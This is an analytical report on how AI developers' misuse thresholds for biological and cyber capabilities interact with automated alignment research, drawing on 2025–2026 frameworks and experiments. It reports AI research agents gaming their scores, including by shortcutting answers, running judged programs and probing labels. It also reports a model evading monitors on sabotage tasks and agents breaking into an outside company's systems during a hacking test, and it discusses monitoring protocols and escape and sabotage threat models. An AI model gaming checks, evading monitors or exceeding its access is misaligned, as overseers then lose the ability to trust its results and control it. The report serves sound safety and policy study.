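# Misuse-capability thresholds and the window for internal automated alignment research

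## What is the window for automated alignment research, and what would it mean to end it?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems safe and well-intentioned. Researchers study why models lie under pressure, flatter users or cheat on tasks they cannot complete, and look for ways to train these faults out. They also build tests and monitoring tools so developers can learn how a model behaves before trusting it with anything important. Until recently, people did nearly all of this work themselves.

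In automated alignment research, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) propose, run and interpret the work. Agents can already do some of this. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, showed that they can find fixes for faults that public tests measure well. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the work into experiments, conceptual research on what developers should aim for and how to measure it, and direct work on making a particular system behave better. Today's agents are best suited to experiments. People still have to decide which measurements are worth improving, as the forum writer frmsaul (2026) points out in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*.

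Developers hope to extend the arrangement from one generation of models to the next. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) outline the process in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Agents and human researchers study how to align the next model, then estimate the probability that it is not scheming, that is, pursuing a hidden objective. If the probability is high enough, the new model joins the workforce and helps to assess its successor. Early on, people choose the research directions and judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Later, the agents devise the methods and assemble much of the safety assessment, and people review the results roughly as a funding body reviews a grant. The plan depends on a first generation that is not scheming. Even then, Bowkis and colleagues doubt that it is safe, because honest agents could still produce a convincing assessment with errors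 that no reviewer catches.

Ajeya Cotra, then a senior adviser at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in October 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all expect AI systems to do a growing share of their safety work. The reason is speed. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in the essay *AI for AI safety* (March 2025), describes two feedback loops. In one, capable AI systems speed up the development of more capable ones. In the other, people use AI systems they can already use safely to get better at making and judging the next ones. If only the first loop runs on AI labour, human researchers have to keep up with it without AI help. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Carlsmith expects them to run out of time in that case unless developers hold back considerably.

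The window is the period in which AI can do useful alignment research and developers can still use it for that purpose at acceptable risk. Cotra thinks the plan makes sense only if the window lasts at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, says in summary that she expects perhaps a year or less between AI automating AI research and uncontrollably powerful systems arriving. The plan may therefore have little time to spare, and anything that closes the window a few months early could make it fail.

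### Why the length matters to people planning work now

Suppose a researcher is about to spend two years on experiments that agents will later be able to run in a week. It seems sensible to leave those experiments until then and work instead on something the agents will do badly, or on techniques for using the first capable agents safely. Cotra gives similar advice about preparing for powerful AI in general, which is to do now the work that AI will be worst at later and whatever takes years to set up. In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, Africa (2026) extends this reasoning to funding, arguing that the field should stop funding the capacity to implement ideas because judgement about which questions matter is becoming the scarce resource.

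All of this advice assumes that the window will open and stay open long enough for somebody to do the postponed work. A rough calculation shows how much rides on that. The alignment work that AI does in the window is about

*number of AI workers × share assigned to alignment × length of the window.*

Cotra worries that a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 very capable people might put only 100 of them on safety. That would provide 100 researcher-years over a twelve-month window, or about 33 if the window ended after four months. If a model crosses a prohibited capability threshold before it becomes useful for research, the total is zero, and the experiments that people postponed remain undone.

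A company could make up only part of the loss by assigning more agents, because calendar time matters separately from the amount of labour. Cotra notes that on a deep theoretical problem each insight may depend on the one before it, so a hundred agents working in parallel would still have to take the steps in order.

The timing of the window also matters to anyone hoping to slow AI development. A pause during the window gives both human researchers and AI agents more time to work on safety, while a pause before AI can help gives more time only to the humans. Carlsmith therefore considers the window an especially good time to pause if the capacity for restraint is limited, but is wary of relying on this argument. A developer who promises to slow down at the last moment may not do it, and practicing restraint early may make later restraint easier.

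### Carlsmith's sweet spot

The same essay contains a definition of the window's edges. Carlsmith calls the useful zone the "AI for AI safety sweet spot" and sets two conditions for being in it:

- The most advanced AI systems are capable enough to improve safety radically, if people can get that work out of them. Safety here includes making new systems safely, judging how risky they are, and holding development back when necessary.
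- Those systems have no way of disempowering humanity, given the countermeasures in place. A footnote sets the bar at options that would succeed with non-trivial probability.

The second condition depends on countermeasures, so the upper limit of the sweet spot can move. Better computer security, or better monitoring for AI systems that have escaped control, would let people use more capable models while staying within the sweet spot, and AI could help build both.

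Research could continue past the far edge of the sweet spot, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. This could work if developers had learned enough about shaping the systems' motives, but everyone involved would be taking a much larger risk. Carlsmith is also unsure whether the sweet spot exists. AI might become able to take over before it can help much, or capabilities might advance so fast that the sweet spot lasts only weeks.

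Neither condition covers misuse by people. A model that runs excellent alignment experiments and has no prospect of seizing power would easily meet both, even if it could guide a moderately trained biologist through making a dangerous pathogen. Whether a laboratory can use such a model at acceptable risk is a separate question, which Carlsmith did not need to answer because he was writing about AI systems that seek power for themselves. Cotra's looser definition requires the window to come before AI systems are uncontrollably powerful "or have created unacceptable levels of risk", and the second phrase could plausibly cover a person planning an attack with a model's help. Much of the disagreement is about whether it should cover that kind of risk when the model is used only inside the laboratory.

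Drawing the window as a stretch along a single line of capability hides the fact that skill at biology, hacking and alignment research could arrive in almost any order. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that capability obviously has more than one dimension, but allowed that a single line is reasonable in a toy model. The simplification does little harm for most other purposes.

### Harm by a person and harm by a model

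A misuse threshold is a capability level at which a model could substantially help a person cause serious harm, here by biological or cyber attack. This help is usually called uplift, and it is measured by how much the model raises the person's chance of success above what other available tools give. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives no uplift, even if the text looks alarming. An autonomy threshold is a capability level at which a model could itself cause serious harm, or carry out AI research without human direction. Several developers have included both kinds of threshold in a safety framework, a published policy that ties capability levels to required precautions.

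The two kinds of harm differ in whether the danger depends on a person who wants the harm. If an employee asks a model for help with a virus, removing the employee removes the danger. If a model sabotages an experiment because its training gave it a goal that nobody intended, the danger would remain even if everyone on the staff had good intentions.

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in two footnotes to *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report on how companies use their own models. Their examples of harm by the model itself are sabotaging a company's safety work, giving its leaders misleading strategic advice, and persuading researchers to help it escape. Their examples of misuse involve both employees and outsiders. A rogue employee might use the system to do harm directly, or tamper with the next model's training so that it stays secretly loyal to that employee. Outsiders,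 such as a foreign state or a terrorist group, might steal the model or run hidden jobs on the company's computers. The report excludes these forms of misuse from its scope and concentrates on loss of control and the secret accumulation of power.

The two kinds of harm require different precautions. To prevent misuse by people, a developer relies first on safeguards, the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. Safeguards work only while the developer runs the model. Anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it without the safeguards, so theft of the weights removes most of the protection. The other weak point is insiders, the people with authorised access to a model or its weights, including employees, contractors and outside testers. Refusals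 and account checks do very little against a model with bad goals of its own, so the developer has to monitor what the model does, limit what it can access, and find out what its goals are.

The line is less clear in practice than in the definitions. Skill at breaking into computers helps criminals, and it would also help a model trying to escape its developer's control. A laboratory can therefore learn something about one danger by testing for the other, even though the two are different.

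### Use inside the laboratory

Internal deployment is the use of a model by its developer's own staff and systems, whether or not the developer also releases it. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research define it more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that built it. They say three features distinguish internal from external use: lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged application. Internal deployment can last for months before a public release, as it did with GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it.

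Safeguards may be weaker internally because a company can start using a model before adding them. Researchers also keep "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, because some experiments require them. An employee with access to such a model can use abilities that are blocked in the public version. Stix and colleagues expect some pressure toward weaker internal safeguards, since safeguards often make a model less capable and a company risks less damage to its reputation when only its own employees use the model.

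Privileged access concerns who those users are. A company might make a new model available to all employees, perhaps including contractors, or only to selected teams or a few executives. Giving fewer people access reduces the number who might misuse the model, but also the number of colleagues who could notice misuse. AI systems may also be users, when one model calls another as part of its work.

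Stix and colleagues use the term "privileged application" for the ways those insiders use the model. These range from help with everyday tasks to the replacement of whole teams, and automated alignment research is closer to the latter. An agent that runs its own experiments needs computing power, software tools and probably access to the company's code. A dishonest employee in charge of the agent could use the same permissions for other purposes.

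Restricting a model to internal use therefore has mixed effects on misuse risk. Millions of strangers lose access to the model, but the few people who keep it face weaker barriers and have more powerful tools. Whether the overall risk rises or falls depends on the practices of particular companies. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues called their comparison of internal and public systems speculative because outsiders had little insight into what companies do.

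### Three meanings of "end"

Suppose a developer's newest model crosses a misuse threshold, and someone says the window for automated alignment research has ended. That could mean at least three things, and people who argue about it do not always mean the same one.

Ending the window could mean telling the laboratory to stop using a given model, and any stronger one, for alignment research. The laboratory would then fall back on older models and people. Supporters of this instruction have to show that the research itself adds a serious risk and that stopping it would remove that risk. The second claim is harder to show than it sounds, because a laboratory that halts its experiments but leaves the weights on its servers still has a model that somebody could steal.

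It could instead be advice to planners. A funder deciding in January what to support would assume no help from AI after March and pay people to do the work that cannot wait. The advice might be sound even if no laboratory stopped its automated research. Researchers outside the big companies, for instance, depend on what those companies choose to sell, and Cotra thinks a developer far enough ahead might keep its best systems to itself. That could close the window for outsiders even while the developer's staff continued the research.

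Ending the window could also mean that research may continue only under stated conditions, such as stronger protection of the weights, fewer people with access, or records of what each person asks the model to do. If the developer takes three months to meet the conditions, research stops for those three months and then resumes, but if the developer can never meet them, the conditions amount to a ban.

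Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, a security officer might insist on conditions but think a ban absurd, while a cautious funder might plan as though a ban were certain. The following sections test all three claims against the record of 2025 and 2026.

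## Which misuse thresholds exist, and what do they require of internal use?

Developers' commitments for models that cross a misuse threshold are mostly voluntary. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, surveys the published safety frameworks of twelve companies. All twelve commit to safeguards on how people use released models, eleven commit to protecting model weights, and eight set conditions for halting development. METR lists nine common elements, which do not include limits on internal use.

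### Help with biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons (CB-1 and CB-2). A model reaches CB-1 when it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a known kind of weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

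CB-2 concerns new weapons and much more capable people. Anthropic has in mind a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from leading universities. Without AI help, such a team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace that specialist for the whole project, from designing the weapon to using it, and the harm could be at least as bad as COVID-19.

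OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) draws a similar distinction between two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if people could connect it to laboratory equipment and it could then complete the whole engineering process by itself. Critical is therefore partly an autonomy threshold, even though OpenAI classifies it under biology.

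Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and groups them under misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. In the late-2025 version that METR quotes, a model reaches the first level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons when it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale.

The companies measure uplift against different baselines. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, Anthropic's CB-2 with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind with a world without generative AI. Since these baselines stay fixed, a model can cross a threshold even when a rival's product already gives the same help to anyone. Crossing a threshold therefore shows that a model is dangerous compared with an earlier world, but not how much danger one more laboratory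 adds by keeping such a model on its own servers.

If another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided overall risk does not meaningfully rise, OpenAI announces the change, and its safeguards stay stronger than the other developer's.

### Help with cyberattacks

OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the search for useful flaws and the writing of programs that exploit them. A model is Critical if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. Both describe a model working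 more or less alone, so this threshold too is close to an autonomy threshold.

Google DeepMind's framework also covers cyberattacks, according to METR. Anthropic's policy has no formal cyber threshold. METR listed cyber operations among the threats an earlier version covered, but the table of thresholds in the July 2026 version does not include them.

An Anthropic model could therefore become able to hack at an expert level without crossing any of the company's misuse thresholds. It might still cross the threshold for "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings", which concerns harm by the model itself. That threshold applies to systems that people rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage with catastrophic results.

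### Which duties reach inside the laboratory

The duties that follow a crossing are of three kinds. The table sets them out for the two companies whose thresholds are clearest.

| Threshold | Safeguards on outside users | Security for the weights | Internal use and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Filters on harmful content, access checks, constant searches for ways around the safeguards | Existing controls or better | No specific duty |
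| Anthropic, CB-2 | At least as strong, covering more kinds of use | At least as strong; for the industry, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 | No specific duty |
| OpenAI, High in biology | Required before release | OpenAI's High standard | No specific duty |
| OpenAI, High in cyber | Required for release | OpenAI's High standard | Safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment |
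| OpenAI, Critical in either | OpenAI must first specify a Critical standard | OpenAI must first specify a Critical standard | Halt further development until both standards exist |

Anthropic separates its plans as a company from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. The recommendations for CB-1 and CB-2 cover harm from people who use the company's products or steal the model weights. They address employees only at a later threshold, where AI can replace or dramatically speed up large teams of top researchers. Anthropic recommends that, at that threshold, even a malicious insider with the highest level of access, including the chief executive, should get no significant help toward causing a catastrophe. It adds that developers must account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than their products. Its own plans for that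 stage include central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for worrying behaviour by both human insiders and AI systems.

In May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security had to stop for models at the biological threshold. It argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people getting an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a trick that defeats the safeguards for almost any request, than through theft. In its view, the relatively few employees who might be able to steal the model did not change the risk much. Anthropic had announced in October 2024 that internal users of such models would still face access controls and monitoring, though not the heavily tested safeguards it planned for the public.

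Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report must cover a model that only Anthropic's staff use if its risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models already covered. Any model that Anthropic deploys internally for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition automatically. Automated alignment research on that scale would therefore bring a model into the report regardless of its biological capabilities, and the report would then have to cover its weapons-related risks as well. A large improvement in pathogen design would not by itself bring a purely internal model into the report.

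According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The commitments to delay in the 2026 version are narrower. They apply to models that have crossed the automated-research threshold, and only in certain competitive situations. Neither CB-1 nor CB-2 requires Anthropic to stop any internal work, though the company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

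In OpenAI's framework, the High threshold mainly governs release, while the Critical threshold governs development. High also requires OpenAI to protect a model's weights during development, which affects how researchers store and handle a model that the public may never see. For cyber capabilities, High also requires safeguards against misalignment before OpenAI deploys the model internally on a large scale.

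OpenAI adds this duty for cyber because a model that can hack and work alone for long periods could get past the monitoring the company relies on to track every other risk. At Critical, the safeguards must also hold against malicious people inside and outside OpenAI.

Under both companies' written policies, a model that could teach a novice to make a known pathogen may continue to do alignment research as long as the company protects the weights. Ending the window at that point would go beyond what either company has promised. OpenAI's Critical level, by contrast, calls for halting development, which could directly delay the next generation of automated researchers, but it does not clearly forbid using a finished model to run experiments.

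### How developers judge a crossing

Developers test biological thresholds indirectly, because they cannot ask novices to make weapons and count how many succeed. OpenAI starts with automated tests and decides beforehand what scores would suggest that a model has crossed the threshold. It gives the model the best tools available and uses a version that almost never refuses, since a determined attacker might get around refusals. The biology tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent, and include troubleshooting laboratory procedures. OpenAI treats any result as a lower bound on the model's abilities because people may later find better ways to elicit them.

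OpenAI can then commission slower studies, including work in real laboratories. Because no single score is decisive, an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leaders can accept or reject.

The most direct evidence about biology comes from uplift trials, which test how much access to a model helps novices, but these trials are slow. When it rewrote its policy in February, Anthropic (2026) reported that its models passed most of the biology tests that staff could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. But those tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. It applied the stronger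 safeguards despite this uncertainty.

Such caution makes sense when the result is another filter on a public product, because adding the filter a year early only means annoying refusals for some biologists. Acting early does much more harm if crossing the threshold also ends internal alignment research. The laboratory would lose its automated researchers as soon as its tests could no longer prove the model harmless, which could happen well before the model was able to give anyone dangerous help. A rule to end the window at a biological threshold would need to state whether it takes effect when the model is likely to be dangerous or as soon as the laboratory can no longer show that it is safe.

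Cyber tests can give clearer results because a tester can see directly whether an attack on a test system works. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company judged Astra, the first model it rated Critical. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that material about those flaws might have been in the training data, so it built a second test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. Astra ran its own code on the target much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and produced far less text in the process. It also found and used two unreported flaws during the test.

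Experts then led assessments of a browser and an operating system, both well defended. Astra found previously unknown flaws in each and combined them into working attacks. In the browser test, opening a file was enough to let the model run commands on the computer running the browser.

This is strong evidence of skill, and much more concrete than anything available for biology. But the definition requires success against "many" hardened critical systems, and the published examples come from browsers and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge that the skill would carry over to other targets. That judgement seems reasonable, but two companies with the same results could still date the crossing of the threshold several weeks apart.

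### What the Critical rating did to work inside OpenAI

OpenAI's response to Astra is an example of a misuse threshold restricting internal work. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and better protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent.

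Read literally, the framework called for OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In practice, the higher threshold acted as a set of conditions on internal use. OpenAI drew up stricter requirements and paused only the work that did not meet them.

The misuse threshold was only one cause of that summer's slowdown. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to Astra's cyber ability and to an incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks after the incident. Astra was not involved, so that pause should not count as an effect of the misuse threshold. The largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August while OpenAI set stricter safety and security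 requirements for it. OpenAI's account does not show how long that run would have waited if only one of the two causes had been present.

Many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August, when OpenAI reported that it was moving safety and alignment work to the new secure environments first. The company therefore gave alignment research priority rather than treating it as a risk to remove before other work could continue. The post contains no figure for how long particular experiments had to wait.

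The new conditions also required ongoing monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system finding something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alert was false. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity.

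OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, so a fixed budget would support about a sixth fewer agents. Over a twelve-month window, the lost labour would equal about two months of research, though the calendar time would still be available. This loss is substantial but far smaller than the loss from stopping the work.

By the time OpenAI released Astra in September, it had added another condition. Staff now evaluate a model's alignment before internal use begins, and the evaluation can block that use (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026). The *Safety overview* also reports that Astra sometimes evaded monitors on sabotage tasks when testers instructed it to. Monitoring can therefore justify some internal use at Critical, but it is weaker support for giving a model whatever access its research might need.

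OpenAI has since begun to attach precautions to stages of development as well as to thresholds. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards), whether or not the model has crossed a misuse threshold. The headings of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, list precautions for each stage: isolated environments for research; alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment; and protection against both misuse and misalignment for external deployment. Only the external deployment heading mentions misuse.

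### What the law adds

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI now reinforce the voluntary frameworks. Anthropic describes all three as requiring developers of the most advanced models to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Companies still decide much of what their frameworks contain. SB 53, as METR quotes it, requires large developers to publish a framework, comply with it, and describe the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. Companies that sign the European code must define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

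OpenAI wrote a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European requirements. Its upper two tiers for biology and cyber repeat the definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. However, its definition of severe harm covers much smaller harms, including a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's definition starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

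The legal framework applies to models that OpenAI has released. It extends to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. It does not cover an employee asking an unreleased model for help with a pathogen, because the model would be obeying a person. Reaching a high tier does not by itself forbid internal use. OpenAI may approve both continued development and use by its own staff if it judges that the risk left after safeguards is acceptable.

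## Would a misuse threshold leave any window at all?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has promised to stop alignment research when a model crosses its lowest biological threshold. A stricter rule would bar anyone, even inside the company that built the model, from using it for alignment research once it crosses any misuse threshold. That rule leaves a window only if AI becomes useful for alignment research before it crosses the threshold. The record of 2025 and 2026 suggests that AI crosses the threshold first.

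### When models reached the thresholds

Anthropic acted first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its package of safeguards and security measures for models that might seriously help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable. It had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need ASL-3, but it thought a model soon might and wanted the protections working before then. Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time as Opus 4 but released it under the lower ASL-2 standard.

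OpenAI took a similar step two months later with ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and runs code for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level (*ChatGPT Agent System Card*, 2025). In August, it gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 the same rating, again as a precaution.

The cyber rating came later. In November 2025 OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High, but it expected models to cross the line soon. The first to do so was GPT-5.3-Codex, on 5 February 2026. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding useful flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to attack at scale or avoid discovery.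 It chose a test for each skill, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. Because the tests were easier than real attacks on well-defended targets, OpenAI concluded only that it could not rule out High. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, put it more firmly on social media, writing that the model "hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026).

The previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, missed the rating because it was not consistent enough. OpenAI measures consistency with CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can find and exploit real flaws in web applications. GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90%, which OpenAI described as comparable.

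### Early auditing agents

AI agents were already doing some alignment work in 2025. In July, Anthropic described three agents that audit other models, which it tested on models with faults that researchers had planted:

- An investigator looked for a hidden goal. It succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings.
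- An evaluation agent wrote tests for a behaviour that researchers had specified. In 88% of runs, its tests could tell models with the behaviour from models without it.
- A red-teaming agent held hundreds of conversations with a model in search of anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced.

Anthropic built the red-teaming agent for its assessment of the Claude 4 models, so the agent was in use by about the time Opus 4 came out. If auditing counts as alignment research, the window opened at about the time Anthropic began treating a model as dangerous. But these agents looked for faults and did not try to invent fixes. The first clear case of agents proposing new methods, testing them and deciding what to try next came in April 2026.

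### The April 2026 experiment

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak model stands in for human supervisors, and the strong model for a future AI system that knows more than they do. A good method would let the strong model learn the intended lesson without copying its teacher's mistakes.

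The measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

*PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (best possible score − teacher's score)*

The best possible score is what the student reaches when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's. For example, a teacher might be right 60% of the time, and its student could reach 80% with correct answers. If the student reaches 70% using only the teacher's answers, it has recovered half of the 20-point gap, so the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

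In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, the teacher was a model with half a billion parameters and the student had four billion. The models' main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and reached 0.97. With the invented scores above, the researchers' student would be right 64.6% of the time and the agents' student 79.4%. The agents' work cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

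Each agent had its own workspace, a forum for sharing results with the others, a place to store code, and a server that returned the PGR for any set of predictions the agent submitted. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting training examples, and left the rest to the agent. Anthropic found that agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still reached almost three times the human score. Agents also did worse when told to follow a fixed sequence of steps.

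One of their methods, which scored 0.75, checked whether the teacher's label for each example fitted the labels of similar examples, using the strong model's internal representation to measure similarity. It combined this check with a few other signals and trained the student on the better half of the data. Many of the directions that worked were ones Wen and colleagues had expected to fail.

The comparison with the two researchers favors the agents. The researchers only tuned published methods, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also submit as many attempts as they liked and see their test score each time, so they could adapt to the quirks of that test. Testing their methods on problems the agents had not worked on was a fairer check. The best method scored 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, and the code score was about twice the human result.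 Another strong method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code.

Some agents cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, and told the student to choose that answer without consulting the teacher. Others ran the programs they were supposed to be judging, or worked out correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught and patched the tricks, but new ones kept appearing.

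The least encouraging result came when Wen and colleagues took a method that had scored 0.78 on the small models and applied it to a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. The gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The method relies on the model's own opinion of each answer, and they suspect their way of getting that opinion from Sonnet 4 was too crude. They tried only one method, so the other ideas might still work at that scale, but as of April nobody had shown that they did.

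### Ten alignment failures

Anthropic published a broader study in August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents ten faults to fix, one at a time, including deception, flattery, invented facts and obedience to jailbreaks. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

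The score was the share of the distance to a perfect result that the method closed, combined across three to five public tests. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that failed to improve even one of them scored zero. They added several other controls:

- They kept one further test secret from the agents and used the operating system's permissions to block access to it.
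- They rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.
- A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, read the code before each run. It rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.
- The agents had to write up each method before seeing its result, which stopped them from changing the explanation afterwards.

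The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for gaming a reward. All ten beat the untrained model on the secret test, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Most also held up under Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose fixes for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea for each fault, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct contest, and suggests that agents could find promising methods for people to refine.

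The controls caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. The check on general ability, however, could not reliably detect a fall of less than about 11 points. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Methods that agents developed using only one test also tended not to generalise. One closed 71% of the gap on the test it targeted but made almost no difference on a related test and worsened results on another.

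In the test closest to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly stronger model, an unfinished version of Opus 4.8 that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The best of more than 50 attempts used only about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit that produced both percentages, so the comparison favours it. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks. Even so, this result is much better evidence of practical value than the failed transfer in April.

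### What the order of events means

Put together, the two sequences look like this:

| Date | Misuse thresholds | Alignment research by AI |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4 under ASL-3 | A red-teaming agent helps to assess the Claude 4 models |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | Anthropic describes its three auditing agents |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cyber; Anthropic releases Opus 4.6 under ASL-3 | |
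| April 2026 | | Opus 4.6 agents reach a PGR of 0.97 |
| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra | Opus 4.8 agents reduce ten faults; Sonnet 5 helps to align Opus 4.8 |

A strict rule tied to the first biological threshold would have barred Opus 4 from alignment research in May 2025, eleven months before the April results. It would also have prevented the April experiment, because Anthropic had put Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. The rule would have left no window for this research, though customers could have gone on using Opus 4.6 for other work.

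April is arguably the wrong opening date, because the agents' method did not improve a production model. A higher standard of usefulness moves the opening to August or later, which is worse for the strict rule. Counting the auditing agents moves the opening earlier, to about May 2025, and the window is then very short at best.

The choice of threshold matters more. Both companies first acted because they could not rule out danger. A rule that waited for proof of danger, or one tied to a higher threshold, would close the window later. Anthropic judged, with less confidence than it wanted, that Opus 4.6 had not reached its next threshold for such weapons, partly because experts who used the model still made errors that would have ruined their protocols. A rule set at that threshold would have allowed the April experiment, and one set at OpenAI's Critical level for cyber would have left about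 four months between the April results and the Astra announcement. The window is empty when a rule combines a low threshold with a precautionary test for crossing it, which is how both companies have applied their lowest thresholds.

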